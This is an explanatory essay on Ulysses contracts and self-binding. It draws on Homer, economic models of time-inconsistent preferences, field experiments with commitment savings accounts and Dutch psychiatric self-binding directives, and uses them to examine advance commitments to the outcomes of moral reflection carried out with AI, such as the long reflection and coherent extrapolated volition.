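# Ulysses contracts and self-binding as models for committing in advance to moral reflection with AI

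## What is a Ulysses contract, and how could it apply to moral reflection with AI?

In a Ulysses contract, a person asks others to hold them to a decision later, even if they object by then. The name comes from the hero of Homer's *Odyssey*, known to the Romans as Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast. The best-known modern use is in psychiatry. For example, someone with bipolar disorder may write, while well, that doctors should treat them during their next episode whatever they say at the time.

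A newer use of the idea involves artificial intelligence. Some people hope AI will help humanity think better about ethics than it has so far, and a few have proposed agreeing in advance to follow the conclusions. A person or society that did this would be deciding now how much say a later self will have, which looks a lot like what Ulysses did. How similar the two cases are depends on the details of the story.

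### Ulysses and the Sirens

In Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey* (trans. A. T. Murray, 1919), the goddess Circe warns Ulysses that his ship will soon pass the Sirens, who sing to sailors from a meadow, surrounded by a great heap of the bones of men who came to listen. She advises him to have the crew row past with wax in their ears. If he wants to hear the song, they should tie him hand and foot to the mast, and add more ropes if he begs them to let him go. Ulysses gives the men these orders. When the singing starts, he signals with his brows for them to free him. Two of them, Perimedes and Eurylochus, tighten the ropes while the others keep rowing. Once the song is out of earshot, the men take out the wax and untie him.

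The story has five main parts. First, Ulysses gives the order. Second, under the song, he wants to cancel it. Third, his crew cannot hear the song, so it does not affect them. Fourth, the danger is real, and Ulysses knows of it from someone else. Fifth, the episode ends, after which he is free and, as far as the poem shows, wants to get home just as he did before.

The Sirens claim to know everything that happens on earth, and they promise that a man who listens will go on his way "not only charmed, but wiser" (Samuel Butler's 1900 translation). The bones of earlier listeners suggest otherwise, but Ulysses, tied to the mast, cannot tell by listening more closely whether the promise is true.

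In *Ulysses Unbound*, Krzysztof Pelc asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, since he gives them two opposite orders. In Homer this is fairly easy, because Ulysses warned them in the first order that he would give the second, told them what to do when he did, and explained where the warning came from. But with wax in their ears, the crew could not have heard him even if he had discovered an excellent reason to stop while tied to the mast.

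### Precommitment, promises and contracts

Precommitment, or self-binding, means acting now to remove, penalise or delay an option that one expects to want later. *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek, 2007) gives a stricter definition from the social theorist Jon Elster, in which a person commits themselves if their action now removes at least one option they would otherwise have had later, adds none, and is easier than holding out later without help. In Verbeek's example, Ulysses is an office worker who passes a bar called the Sirens on the way home to dinner. He could precommit by taking another road, without anyone's help.

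A Ulysses contract is a form of self-binding that relies on another person. In *Binding the Self*, Franklin-Hall (2023) describes a person, A, who gets another person, B, to agree to make A abide by A's current intentions later, and to ignore any later attempt by A to withdraw that permission. The second promise is essential because without it B would stop when A said to. The arrangement therefore depends entirely on B. Standing and Lawlor's key point in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* (2019) is that a Ulysses contract is useless if others do not respect it later.

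An ordinary promise is weaker than either device, as an episode later in Book 12 shows. Ulysses makes the whole crew swear not to touch the cattle of the sun god, but contrary winds keep the ship on the island for a month and the food runs out. Eurylochus, who had tightened the ropes, argues that starving is the worst of deaths. The hungry men kill the best of the herd while Ulysses, the only one who might have held them to the oath, is asleep.

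Medical writers sometimes use the term more narrowly. *Ulysses revisited* (2024) applies it to advance directives in which a patient authorises compulsory treatment for a period when their competence is temporarily inhibited. This usage assumes that the later self is impaired and that the impairment will pass. Franklin-Hall's definition assumes neither, so it is better suited to AI, where both assumptions are in doubt. Spellecy's dissertation *Ulysses Contracts* (2002) defends Ulysses's original arrangement because it protected his autonomy and plans, but argues that modern contracts differ from it in ways that need further justification.

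### Two cases of moral reflection with AI

"Moral reflection with AI" here refers to two quite different processes. People may use AI to examine, extend or revise their moral views, or an AI may work out what they would conclude.

Suppose Ruth decides to spend a year talking through her ethics with an AI. In January she has ordinary views, such as that she owes more to her children than to strangers and that there is nothing wrong with eating meat. The AI asks her questions, supplies facts and points out where her beliefs conflict. By December she may hold different views, and she may also judge moral views by different standards.

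Some philosophers have proposed something similar for a whole civilisation. The long reflection is a hypothetical period in which humanity, once reasonably safe from extinction and similar disasters, would work out what is of value before doing anything irreversible with the resources of the universe. The EA Forum's page *Long reflection* lists Toby Ord and William MacAskill among the idea's advocates and gives estimates of the period's length ranging from centuries to millions of years. It also cites critics who argue that making the world that safe would itself require large, irreversible decisions of the kind the reflection was supposed to precede.

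In the second case, a country asks an AI to compute what its citizens would conclude about, say, their duties to animals if they had the knowledge and time to think the question through. The citizens don't go through that reflection themselves, so they still have their old values when they read the AI's answer.

The most ambitious version of this is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed two decades ago. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggests that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together, where their extrapolated wishes agree. (The AI in the Tuesday case only reports, and leaves the acting to the citizens.)

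Yudkowsky's notion of the "distance" between a person as they are now and their extrapolated wish is useful for both cases. At short distance, the person would readily agree to the wish once someone explained it, as when Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. At medium distance, they would need extended education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. Ruth covers whatever distance there is gradually, over twelve months, while the citizens receive the end result in a document.

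### Three different promises

Ruth and the citizens could each bind themselves in advance, but there are at least three things that they might promise.

One is a commitment to accept the outcome, a promise to act on whatever the reflection concludes, even if the person objects to the conclusion once it is known. Suppose Ruth makes this promise in January and asks her brother to see that she keeps it. The promise still binds her in December, when her values may well have changed. If they have changed in step with the conclusion, she will not object and her brother will not need to intervene. He will need to only if part of her lags behind, for instance because she now believes that she should give away a third of her income but cannot bring herself to do it. That is ordinary weakness of will, which a Ulysses contract handles well enough.

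The same promise binds the citizens while they still have the values they held when they made it, and they may find the answer appalling. The Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend, has a reference page on CEV with an example in which some ancient Greeks build a CEV mechanism. They look at its output before putting it into effect and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in combat in the future it describes. Looking at the output lets the Greeks catch a malfunction, but it also tempts them to override a sound result. According to the page, people can also agree on a procedure more easily before it has produced an answer.

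Ulysses objects only after he has heard the Sirens' song, whereas the Greeks object with the same judgement they used when they agreed to the mechanism. Holding them to the agreement would therefore overrule the self that made it. The promise could still have a point, since they may have made it precisely because they expected to reject a better answer on the basis of their present values. Yudkowsky is ambivalent about overruling people in this way. Between humans, he thinks a person who has heard the argument and still disagrees should have the final say, but he thinks different precautions apply to a very powerful AI.

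A commitment to limit change works in the opposite direction. It is a rule, set before the reflection, against acting on some changes of value. Ruth might tell her brother in January that he must stop her from cutting off her children, whatever she comes to believe. This binds Ruth in December, but it has an effect only if her values have changed. Of the three promises, it is the closest in form to the ropes, because it protects an earlier aim from later persuasion. On the Tuesday morning, the citizens hardly need such a rule because they still hold the values it protects. It would start to bind them later if the arguments behind the answer persuaded them.

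A reader commenting on Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) proposed a limit of this sort for everyone, a precommitment tied to humanity's values as of 2026. The reader argued that if almost everybody came to hold values that people in 2026 actively hate, some all-consuming ideology had probably taken over. But the reader also objected that past civilisations with the same rule would probably have locked in wives' obedience to their husbands.

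Ruth could also promise less than either of these. A commitment to finish the process is a promise not to stop, or not to act, until the agreed steps of reflection are complete. It leaves open what anyone does with the conclusion. In March Ruth is so taken with a new idea that she wants to sell the house, and in June the conversations upset her and she wants to quit. The promise binds her both times, though her values have partly changed and may be about to change again. The citizens only have to wait, without switching off the computation or acting on a partial result, and their values stay the same throughout.

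The long reflection would need a commitment on a huge scale to finish it. Most of the people who had to keep that commitment would be descendants of those who made it, and their values would have drifted. Wei Dai worries that humanity might end such a process early out of collective overconfidence. Ord, replying to the essay, describes the long reflection as a continuation of the messy moral improvement that philosophy, politics, civil society and religion have produced over thousands of years, and argues against cutting it off now.

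### Who can judge the result?

Expecting to change one's mind is not in itself a reason to bind oneself in advance. Verbeek contrasts Ulysses with Mark, an 11-year-old who thinks girls are "totyally yucky" but has noticed that slightly older boys disagree. Like Ulysses, Mark can foresee wanting something he does not want now. But unlike Ulysses, he has no grounds to distrust his later judgement, since what is good for a boy of 11 is not always good for a boy of 16. Verbeek advises Mark to make no decision and let the change come.

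In January Ruth cannot tell which of the two she resembles. She has reason to distrust her changed views. Wei Dai lists among humanity's flaws that people are easily manipulated by flattery and by philosophical arguments that only sound plausible, and a year of conversation with an AI could contain plenty of both. The order of the topics might also matter. The commenter who proposed the 2026 limit points out that everything a person learns changes them and frames what they learn next, so Ruth might reach different conclusions depending on whether she started with Western or Eastern philosophy, and be content either way. But she began the conversations to learn something, and people who learn something about ethics usually end up with changed views.

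A Ulysses contract normally doesn't change the standards by which the person it binds will later judge it. Once untied, Ulysses still wants to get home, and he can remember the bones of the Sirens' victims and decide whether the ropes were a good idea. Standing and Lawlor imagine a considerate crew who tell him he can come back later, without the mast, if he still wants to visit the Sirens once he can no longer hear their song. The offer makes sense because the song's effect wears off. A patient who has recovered can likewise say whether the treatment was right. When someone who has lived through the consequences of a decision approves of it, this is called retrospective endorsement.

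The effects of moral reflection are meant to last. If Ruth says in December that the year did her good, she is using standards that the year may have given her. If she had seen her December conclusions in January and been horrified, she would have been using the standards she meant to examine. The citizens have only their old values for judging an answer that may imply they would drop those values on reflection. An outsider is not obviously better placed. Ruth's brother took no part in the conversations, so they cannot have misled him, but he also missed anything true they may have taught her.

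## Why would a rational person restrict their own later choices?

The theory of self-binding starts from cases where people can foresee that they will no longer prefer their plan when the time comes to act, even though they will have learned nothing new. The simplest view of rational choice assumes that their preference will last. On that view, an extra option cannot hurt, because anyone who does not want it can ignore it, and Ulysses could listen to the Sirens and sail on without ropes.

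### Plans that their maker will not keep

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gave an early mathematical account of such cases. He imagines someone with a fixed stock of goods to use up over a period, who on the first day picks the plan that looks best from that day. Strotz finds that if this person is free to reconsider later, they will generally not stick to the plan, even if nothing unexpected happens.

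The problem comes from how people discount the future. Someone may give extra weight to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that weight stays the same as the date approaches. They may also give the champagne less weight because September is far away, and this discount shrinks as the months pass. Strotz calculates the value of a plan, as seen from date τ, by adding up λ(t − τ) × u(t) over all dates t (as an integral, since he treats time as continuous). u(t) is the satisfaction the plan gives at t, and λ is a weight that depends only on how far away t is. As τ moves forward, the λ curve moves with it, so two dates that seemed about equally distant last month may have very different weights once one of them is today.

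Only an exponential curve, λ(t) = kᵗ, avoids this, because each further day of waiting reduces the weight by the same proportion. The relative weight of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so the person confirms the old plan whenever they reconsider it. Strotz calls this the harmony case and doubts that many people naturally discount this way. He supposes that most of us overvalue the near future, and that parents and social pressure train us, with mixed success, to behave as though we didn't.

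### A worked example

Suppose a person counts today's rewards in full and all later rewards at half. On Monday they learn that they can have either 6 units of something good on Tuesday or 10 units on Wednesday. Both rewards are still to come, so on Monday they are worth 3 and 5, and the person plans to wait for the 10. On Tuesday the 6 units count in full and the 10 still count as 5, so the person takes the 6.

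| Seen from | 6 units on Tuesday | 10 units on Wednesday | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3 | 5 | wait |
| Tuesday | 6 | 5 | take the 6 |
| Wednesday | 6 at most | 10 | to have waited |

By Wednesday, the 6 units are in the past. Even if the person counts past pleasures in full, those 6 are worth less than the 10 they could be enjoying now. So the person prefers the 10 units both before and after the temptation, and prefers the 6 only on Tuesday.

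Impatience alone does not produce this pattern. Someone who halved a reward's value for each day of delay would be less patient than the person in the example, but consistent. On Monday they would value the rewards at 3 and 2.5, and on Tuesday at 6 and 5. They would plan to take the 6 and then take it, so they would have no reason to bind themselves.

Strotz describes two strategies for people who do foresee that their preferences will change. In consistent planning, they rule out plans they know they will abandon and choose the best of the rest. On Monday, the person expects to take the 6 and plans the week around having 6 units. In precommitment, they make Tuesday's choice impossible or penalize it. If taking the 6 means immediately forfeiting more than 1 unit, it is worth less than 5 on Tuesday, so the person waits. Under certainty, they never incur the penalty and so lose nothing by setting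 it.

The details of the commitment matter. If the forfeit isn't due until Wednesday, then on Tuesday the person counts it at half, like everything else a day away, so it has to exceed 2. A waiting period works without a forfeit. If units requested on Tuesday arrive on Wednesday, the person is again comparing 3 with 5 and lets the request go. A forfeit of 0.5 is worse than none, because the person still takes the 6 and ends the week with 5.5.

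### Reasons and devices

Elster named two books after the Homeric story, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) and *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). The reasons he gives for self-binding include passion, time inconsistency of the kind just described, and an expected change of preference.

Passion is the most familiar reason. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, counts anger, patriotism, religious fervour and revenge as passions, moods that temporarily raise one value above all others. People in such a state may know the consequences of their actions and not care. Time inconsistency doesn't require passion, and the person in the example may be quite calm on Tuesday. An expected change of preference may also be permanent. A student who fears that a well-paid career will make them indifferent to the poor might sign away part of their future income now. It is much less clear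 that they are entitled to do this than when the change is temporary, since the older person may never return to the student's view.

People can restrict their later choices by removing an option, attaching a penalty or imposing a delay. Schelling lists people who remove options by keeping no liquor, television, sleeping pills or car keys in the house. Friends attach a penalty when they bet each other that they will lose weight. Strotz also counts insurance policies and Christmas savings clubs as precommitments, because their returns are often too low to explain why people use them. Legislatures impose a delay when they require two readings of a bill. Delay works against an impulsive self that, in Schelling's description, stays in control long enough to act but not long enough to outlast the wait.

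People can also bind themselves by avoiding information. Seneca writes that after Julius Caesar won the civil war, he found letters to his enemy Pompey from men who had apparently been neutral or hostile. Caesar burned them because, although he was usually moderate in his anger, he preferred to have nothing to be angry about.

The right device depends on the reason for self-binding. A delay helps with anger because anger fades, and it helps with temptation because it pushes both the smaller, sooner reward and the larger, later one into the future. It does little against a lasting change of preference, since a former student who has become prosperous and indifferent will be just as indifferent after a week's wait. Removing the option works whatever the cause, so it is also the worst device to have chosen if the plan turns out to be a bad one.

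Many self-binding devices depend on other people, though a locked cupboard does not. Seneca mentions people who cannot hold their wine and tell their servants to take them away from the party, and others who know how they behave when ill and order that no one obey them until they are well. American law, as Schelling describes it, gives hardly any support to such orders. A person can check into a weight-loss camp but cannot legally bind the management to keep them there when they ask to leave. A promise to oneself is not a contract, because either there is no second party or the second party is oneself and can always release the promise-maker. When Schelling was writing, the only exception under serious legal discussion was a proposal to let psychiatric patients authorise their own later committal.

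It is also unclear who would enforce a vow. A lender has a reason to pursue a debtor, but nobody else loses anything if a man skips the push-ups he vowed to do. *A Ulysses pact with artificial systems* (Gransche, 2019) considers giving machines the job of Ulysses's crew, so that they would hold people to their earlier decisions when their will weakened. Gransche asks whether such machines would help people become virtuous or merely train them to be predictable consumers.

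The reckless self can also bind the sober one. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discusses the traditional claim that precommitment is a cold decision made to forestall hot ones. Ulysses fits that claim, but a man in Schelling's lectures does not. He enlists in a fit of patriotism after an inspiring film, and the army will hold him to his signature long after the mood has gone. Among the dangers of enforceable vows, Schelling lists the possibility that the wrong self may be the first to make one.

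### Binding compared with resolve

People also keep to plans by resolve alone, without any device. The philosophers Edward McClennen, Michael Bratman and Richard Holton have argued in different ways that this can be rational even when the person would rather do something else at the time.

McClennen points out that binding oneself uses up resources that a resolute person keeps. Suppose that binding oneself on Monday takes 1 unit off Wednesday's reward. The bound person then gets 9 and the resolute person gets 10, and on both Monday and Tuesday the person prefers 10 to 9. This is a good argument for being resolute instead of bound, but it is weaker on Tuesday itself, when an unbound person can still take the 6.

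A person has more reason to wait if the same choice will come round again the following week. On the first Tuesday, waiting both times is worth 5 + 5 = 10, and giving in both times is worth 6 + 3 = 9. A person who believes that today's choice will settle next week's therefore has a reason to wait, even with both weeks as valued on Tuesday. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has explained willpower along these lines. But giving in today and waiting next week is worth even more, at 6 + 5 = 11, so this resolve collapses as soon as the person can persuade themselves that today is an exception. Strotz notes how familiar it is for a smoker to say that the next cigarette is the last one.

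Bratman asks the person to consider how they will see the plan once it is over. If they will be glad they kept to it and would regret giving in, that counts in favour of keeping to it now. The test works in the example because on Wednesday the person prefers to have waited, whatever happened on Tuesday. It would not work if giving in on Tuesday changed what they would be glad of on Wednesday, since they might then be content either way.

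Holton thinks temptation often changes what people judge best as well as what they want. On Tuesday the person may sincerely believe that 6 units now are the better choice, and if they reopen the question then, they will answer it badly. A resolution is meant to stop them from reopening it. Holton thinks a habit of not reconsidering is rational unless something has come up that the resolution didn't allow for. *Modeling internal commitment mechanisms and self-control* (Benhabib and Bisin, 2005) builds a related idea into an economic model of saving. The consumer can let an automatic process run, which is prone to overspend, or invoke a control process that is immune to the temptation but requires an internal commitment.

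Resolve fails when the person reconsiders after all, or when each lapse comes with a fresh excuse. Binding does not depend on the person's willpower on the day, but it stops them from acting on a new discovery as firmly as it stops them from giving in to temptation. Schelling imagines an ex-smoker who has arranged to pay a forfeit if anyone sees him smoking. Then he learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke, or someone develops a harmless tobacco. He needs a way out that he could not have used on an ordinary evening when he just wanted a cigarette. For people confined at their own request, Schelling suggests an inspector who finds out why they are screaming and, if they only want cigarettes or heroin, certifies that no one need attend to the screams any further.

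That solution works because the inspector can recognise a craving for nicotine. In March, when Ruth wants to sell the house, her brother would have a harder time telling whether the idea is an infatuation or the first thing she has learned. Making her wait until December would do her fairly little harm in either case, but permanently banning the sale would do her a good deal of harm if the idea was sound. Strotz thinks this kind of uncertainty, about future tastes and opportunities, is why people do not bind themselves more often.

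### What happened when banks offered commitment

Two field experiments in the Philippines show how self-binding works out when ordinary people choose it. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin describe a savings account they designed with a rural bank on the island of Mindanao. Clients chose a date or a target sum and could not withdraw their money before reaching it, except in an emergency. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so it added only the restriction. The bank offered it to 710 randomly chosen clients, and 202 (28 per cent) signed up.

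After twelve months, clients assigned to the offer, including those who turned it down, had increased their savings by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group. The difference was about 81 per cent of what they had held at the start. This estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. There is firmer evidence that they were about 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to have increased their savings at all. A third group heard only a talk encouraging them to save in their existing accounts. Average savings among clients assigned to the offer did not grow significantly more than in this third group, although those clients were again more likely to have increased their savings.

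Most of the benefit went to a minority. About half of those who opened the account made no deposits after the first, and 6 of the 62 who had chosen a target sum reached it within the year. But the clients whose accounts came due seem to have approved of the arrangement. They renewed 109 of the 110 accounts that had reached their date, and everyone who had reached a target sum renewed as well. Some renewed even though their balances would have earned more interest elsewhere. After two and a half years, the gain in bank savings had fallen to 33 per cent and was no longer statistically significant, although the researchers had interpreted the first year's result as a lasting change in saving.

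A stronger contract produced larger average gains but also did more damage. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested it with another Mindanao bank and 913 people from low- and middle-income areas. A marketer visited nearly all of them, helped them draw up a savings plan and offered them an ordinary account with a small gift in it. A random half could also sign a contract to make weekly or fortnightly deposits. If they fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account and gave a penalty to charity. Clients chose the size of the penalty, above a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos depending on their goal. Another quarter of the sample could choose an account like the one in the earlier experiment, and the remaining quarter served as controls.

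By the goal date each person had set, those offered the instalment contract had saved on average 429 pesos more than the controls, even after penalties. The plainer account raised savings by 148 pesos. But 63 of the 114 people who signed the instalment contract defaulted and lost money, typically about a day's wage. Thirty-five of them stopped right after the opening deposit, so they paid a penalty for a commitment that produced almost no saving.

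Bad luck could explain some of the defaults. Illness and lost work are common among the people John studied, and 45 per cent reported at least one emergency within six months. But emergencies should happen at any point in a savings plan, while the defaults came mostly at the beginning, and there were more of them than we would expect from the reported emergencies. John thinks it more likely that many clients misjudged how much commitment they needed. Four out of five had chosen the smallest penalty.

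The people most at risk of this mistake are those who know they have a problem but underestimate it. Suppose the person in the worked example will value Wednesday's reward at 0.5 of its full amount when Tuesday comes, but on Monday expects to value it at 0.58. They predict a choice between 6 and 5.8, and conclude that a forfeit of 0.3 will be enough to make them wait. On Tuesday, with the forfeit, the choice is actually between 5.7 and 5, so they take the 6 units and lose the forfeit. Someone who expects to value the later reward at more than 0.6 thinks they will wait unaided and signs nothing. Someone who knows the true figure either chooses a forfeit above 1 or, if an emergency might make them lose it, decides that the contract is too risky.

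John's survey data fit this account. She asked people to choose between earlier and later sums of money, and how strongly they expected to be tempted by a set of restaurant vouchers. Those whose choices reversed as the earlier sum came closer, but who reported little temptation, were more likely to sign up and then default. Those who reported strong temptation tended not to sign up. The pattern is only suggestive, because barely more than a hundred people signed up, and over-optimism about income may also have contributed. Even so, people with some insight into their own weakness evidently can still fail to choose a commitment that suits them. About two thirds of the clients who completed their plans asked for a second round.

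### Which self should an outsider side with?

An outsider whom both selves ask for help cannot assume, as this section has so far, that Monday's plan is right and only needs protecting. Schelling opens his lectures with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. A whale has taken off Captain Ahab's leg, and three seamen hold him down while the ship's blacksmith approaches with a red-hot iron to seal the wound. Ahab begs them to stop. He is sober, he speaks clearly and he knows what happens to untreated wounds. They burn him anyway, and he later bears them no grudge.

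Schelling first took this for an easy case, since in Ahab's place he would thank the men afterwards. Then he began to wonder whether the thanks would prove they had been right. A man's gratitude for being hurt to save his life does not show that hurting him was right, and the Ahab who gives thanks is no longer the one in pain. Suppose he now hears that his other leg is infected and needs the same treatment. Would he take back his thanks, for fear that the crew might think he wanted it done again? Someone who says in advance that he would choose the iron is no more reliable, because he is unafraid only while he is not about to be burned. Schelling can find no way to weigh an hour of agony against the years of life it makes possible, any more than he could weigh one man's pain against another man's life. He concludes that he is simply taking sides when he backs the Ahab who wants to live.

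Strotz had run into the same difficulty. He thinks that when one person's preferences conflict over time, it is meaningless to say, as economists often do, that consumers are the best judges of their own interests. He compares the person to a family of brothers who live off an estate. The eldest decides how to divide each year's income, and every year the eldest dies. Each brother in charge has his own view of how the others should share, and no one else in the family has a neutral view.

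Still, Strotz suggests as a rule of thumb that people can divide goods sensibly between future dates if none of those dates is close. In the 1950s a Mr Smith is as well placed as anyone to weigh the Mr Smith of 1960 against the Mr Smith of 1970, so we might let him bind himself a couple of years ahead. We should worry about bargains that bring pleasure now and leave him worse off later. The rule favours Monday's preference over Tuesday's in the example, because on Monday neither reward is at hand. But it relies on distance, and distance made Schelling distrust his own courage about the iron. Distance seems harmless when the person already knows what 6 units are like, but it is more worrying when the later self learns something that no one can know beforehand, as Ahab does.

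If an outsider sides with Monday and Wednesday against Tuesday because two days outnumber one, the verdict depends on where the story starts. Schelling describes a patient who begs at night for an end to an unbearable life, is relieved at midday that nobody took this seriously, and begs again the next night. If we start at midday, the night looks like a lapse between two days that agree, but if we start at night, the day looks like the lapse. The daytime patient may have a short memory, or the night-time patient may be in a gloom that will lift at dawn. Schelling also allows that both selves may be authentic, in which case the outsider has to decide how to treat two people with opposite needs fairly.

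Elster proposed a way to identify the authentic self, which Schelling reports in a footnote. Typically one self plans ahead to restrain the other, while the other cares only about the episode it is in. Elster takes the planner to be the authentic self. That gives the expected answer for smokers and for Ulysses, but planning is a skill that people can use for almost any goal. A girl with anorexia may carefully arrange her days so that she never has to eat. A Mr Hyde with foresight would bind Dr Jekyll to keep the potion that turns him into Mr Hyde in the house.

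Schelling does find the choice easy in some cases, but for reasons other than the order of preferences. A person who will not get out of bed cannot properly picture what it will be like to arrive late at work. A man freezing in the winter woods is drowsy, feels no cold and tells his rescuer to leave him alone. In both cases the dissenting self is missing something that an outsider can identify without deciding whose values are better. Even here Schelling is a little uneasy, because he writes only when awake, so no one speaks for the self that might prefer bed.

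Later agreement with an intervention is weakest as evidence when the intervention itself produces that agreement. Schelling mentions families who recapture a relative from a religious cult and try to undo its teaching. If the treatment works, the person will probably thank the family, but without it the same person might have remained grateful to the cult.

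## How does self-binding work in psychiatric care?

The psychiatric proposal that Schelling mentioned became law in the Netherlands in 2008. Patients use a self-binding directive, a kind of psychiatric advance directive. In an advance directive, a person who is well states how they want doctors to treat them in a later mental health crisis. A self-binding directive asks for treatment or admission even if the person refuses it at the time. Psychiatry gives a good idea of what a Ulysses contract demands of the crew, because patients and doctors have to make these documents work.

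### A patient who wants earlier treatment

*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) centres on P, a 48-year-old former electrician with bipolar disorder. He mostly has manic episodes, which last a few months each. People with mania are typically elated and relentlessly energetic, lose their inhibitions and doubts, and often do not realise that they are ill. Between episodes, P is close to his two grown-up children, and everyone who knows him considers him entirely well. When manic, he lets in strangers who rob him and goes out to challenge crack dealers. During one episode he lost his car and everything in his flat. He has been admitted to hospital about twenty times.

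P's complaint is that treatment comes too late. His family recognise an episode early and often report it to his clinical team, but at that stage he refuses treatment and seems to be in control. The law lets doctors treat him anyway only if there is a risk of significant harm to health, as Ruhr University Bochum (2023) explains in a summary of its research on these directives. So the team waits, and by the time P meets this high threshold he has already done much of the damage. For three years he has been asking doctors to detain him as soon as an episode begins, even if he still appears to have some control. He knows what this involves because he has been through compulsory treatment many times, and he hates it.

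### From the first draft to the review

P would draft his directive with a clinician while he is well. Under Gergel and Owen's proposal, he must have decision-making capacity when he drafts it, which means he can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice. He must also be free from pressure, and the treatment he asks for must be one that an appropriate clinician recommends given his earlier episodes.

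The clinician also needs to tell him which requests the hospital cannot meet. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) show why in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, for which they interviewed seven patients with a directive, thirteen professionals and a policy expert in the Netherlands. One patient had asked for biperiden to treat his psychosis, although doctors normally give it to relieve the side effects of other drugs. The staff did not comply, and he concluded that they were saving money. He said that after twenty years he was done with psychiatrists.

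The next step is to list the early signs of an episode. P lists fast speech, irritability, grandiosity, "bible-bashing", going travelling and talking about philosophical questions. Few of these would worry a stranger, and Ruth would talk about philosophical questions on her first day with the AI. But the signs help predict P's mania because he has seen them come before it many times. He can also require several signs together before anyone acts. Gergel and Owen cite a Dutch directive that authorised six weeks of compulsory admission for a woman with bipolar disorder if at least two of eight signs appeared. The signs included unusual spending, inviting people to dinner and buying presents, and neglecting her hygiene.

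Somebody then has to notice the signs and persuade others to take them seriously. One Dutch patient's sister phoned the clinic to say things were going badly, but the staff answered that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong. Within a few weeks it was clear the sister was right. Another patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", but the patient found it hard to say where that ended and hypomania, a milder form of mania, began.

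Once P's signs appear, his team offers him the treatment they agreed on. If he accepts, nobody needs to force him. Several of the people van Melle and colleagues interviewed thought a directive could reduce compulsion by reminding patients of what they had wanted when they were well. If P refuses, or doesn't receive the treatment for some other reason, the team immediately assesses whether he has lost capacity. If he has, they detain him and treat him as the directive recommends, unless new clinical information justifies a change. A tribunal or court supervises the detention in the usual way and also checks that staff are respecting the directive.

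P can add instructions about how long treatment should last, what to try if the first drug fails, and which signs would show he has recovered. These should influence his doctors without binding them. Gergel and Owen also want someone to be accountable if the team ignores the directive, since P would otherwise have little reason to rely on it.

Even a team willing to follow a directive may not have a copy when it is needed. A Dutch psychologist described a woman whose directive asked for medication immediately on admission. The outpatient team didn't tell the ward about it until a week after she arrived, and she went without medication until then. Other crises develop too fast for the plan or take a form that nobody foresaw. The hospital the patient chose may also have no free bed.

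After an episode, the patient and the clinicians can go over what happened and revise the directive. One Dutch patient said she learned more every time she fell ill, and could eventually name the drugs she did and did not want. P has this advantage over Ulysses, who passed the Sirens only once. But some of the Dutch patients and professionals worried that such reviews happen too rarely for a ward to be sure that a directive still expresses what the patient wants.

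### The directive as evidence about capacity

Earlier writers often assumed that a Ulysses clause must bind a patient even while he is still competent, and some thought it was pointless otherwise. Gergel and Owen reject this for ethical reasons, which the next section covers. In their model, a patient may revoke or rewrite his directive whenever he has capacity, and his doctors can enforce it only when he lacks capacity.

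Doctors can already treat some people who lack capacity against their will. The directive changes how they assess capacity. Suppose a doctor who has never met P sees him in the first week of an episode. P is fluent, remembers his history and gives consistent reasons for staying out of hospital. The doctor can judge whether P's views that afternoon are consistent with each other, but not whether they fit with the rest of his life. The directive lets the doctor compare them with what P said in his own words when he had capacity. Under the proposal, the assessors must take it into account when they decide whether he has lost capacity.

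Fluency is a poor guide to capacity in mania. Loss of capacity in manic patients is strongly associated with loss of insight into the illness, and with trouble applying to themselves information that they understand in the abstract. A patient may be able to explain what mania does to people and still not see that it is happening to him. P describes this experience, saying that everything seems so real that he thinks everybody else has the diagnosis wrong.

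Gergel and Owen cite a study that found impaired capacity in 97 per cent of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania. Patients often regain capacity in about a month, and assessors who use structured methods agree well with one another. These findings make it plausible that doctors can tell when a manic patient has lost capacity. However, the 97 per cent were already ill enough to be in hospital, and P wants his doctors to act weeks earlier. Mania usually comes on gradually, so it is hard to determine exactly when capacity is lost, and Gergel and Owen think doctors need assessment tools designed for the states before and after full mania. If the assessors conclude that P still has capacity in the first week, they have to leave him alone, whatever he wrote in his directive. He therefore gets what he wants only if he loses capacity before he does the damage, or if the directive helps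 assessors see a loss they would otherwise have missed.

When Gergel and Owen wrote, the Dutch law seemed to them to omit this test. It required the patient to have capacity when writing the directive, but apparently allowed enforcement based on the listed signs alone. Under such a rule, the woman with eight signs could have been kept in hospital for six weeks after giving a dinner party and overspending on presents. The signs may well have meant mania in her case, but they also overlap with ordinary variation in how people behave.

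### What the law allows

Dutch patients' organisations had campaigned for the 2008 law because a 1994 reform allowed compulsory admission only for immediate danger, and they wanted patients to be able to arrange it sooner for themselves. Since January 2020 the rules have been part of the Law on Compulsory Mental Health Care (Wvggz in Dutch). *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compares three countries and sets out the Dutch law's requirements. Anyone aged 16 or over who has capacity can write a directive in consultation with the professional treating them, and an independent physician must assess their capacity. The directive must describe the circumstances that call for compulsory treatment and what the treatment should be. It must also set a maximum duration and say when the treatment has to stop.

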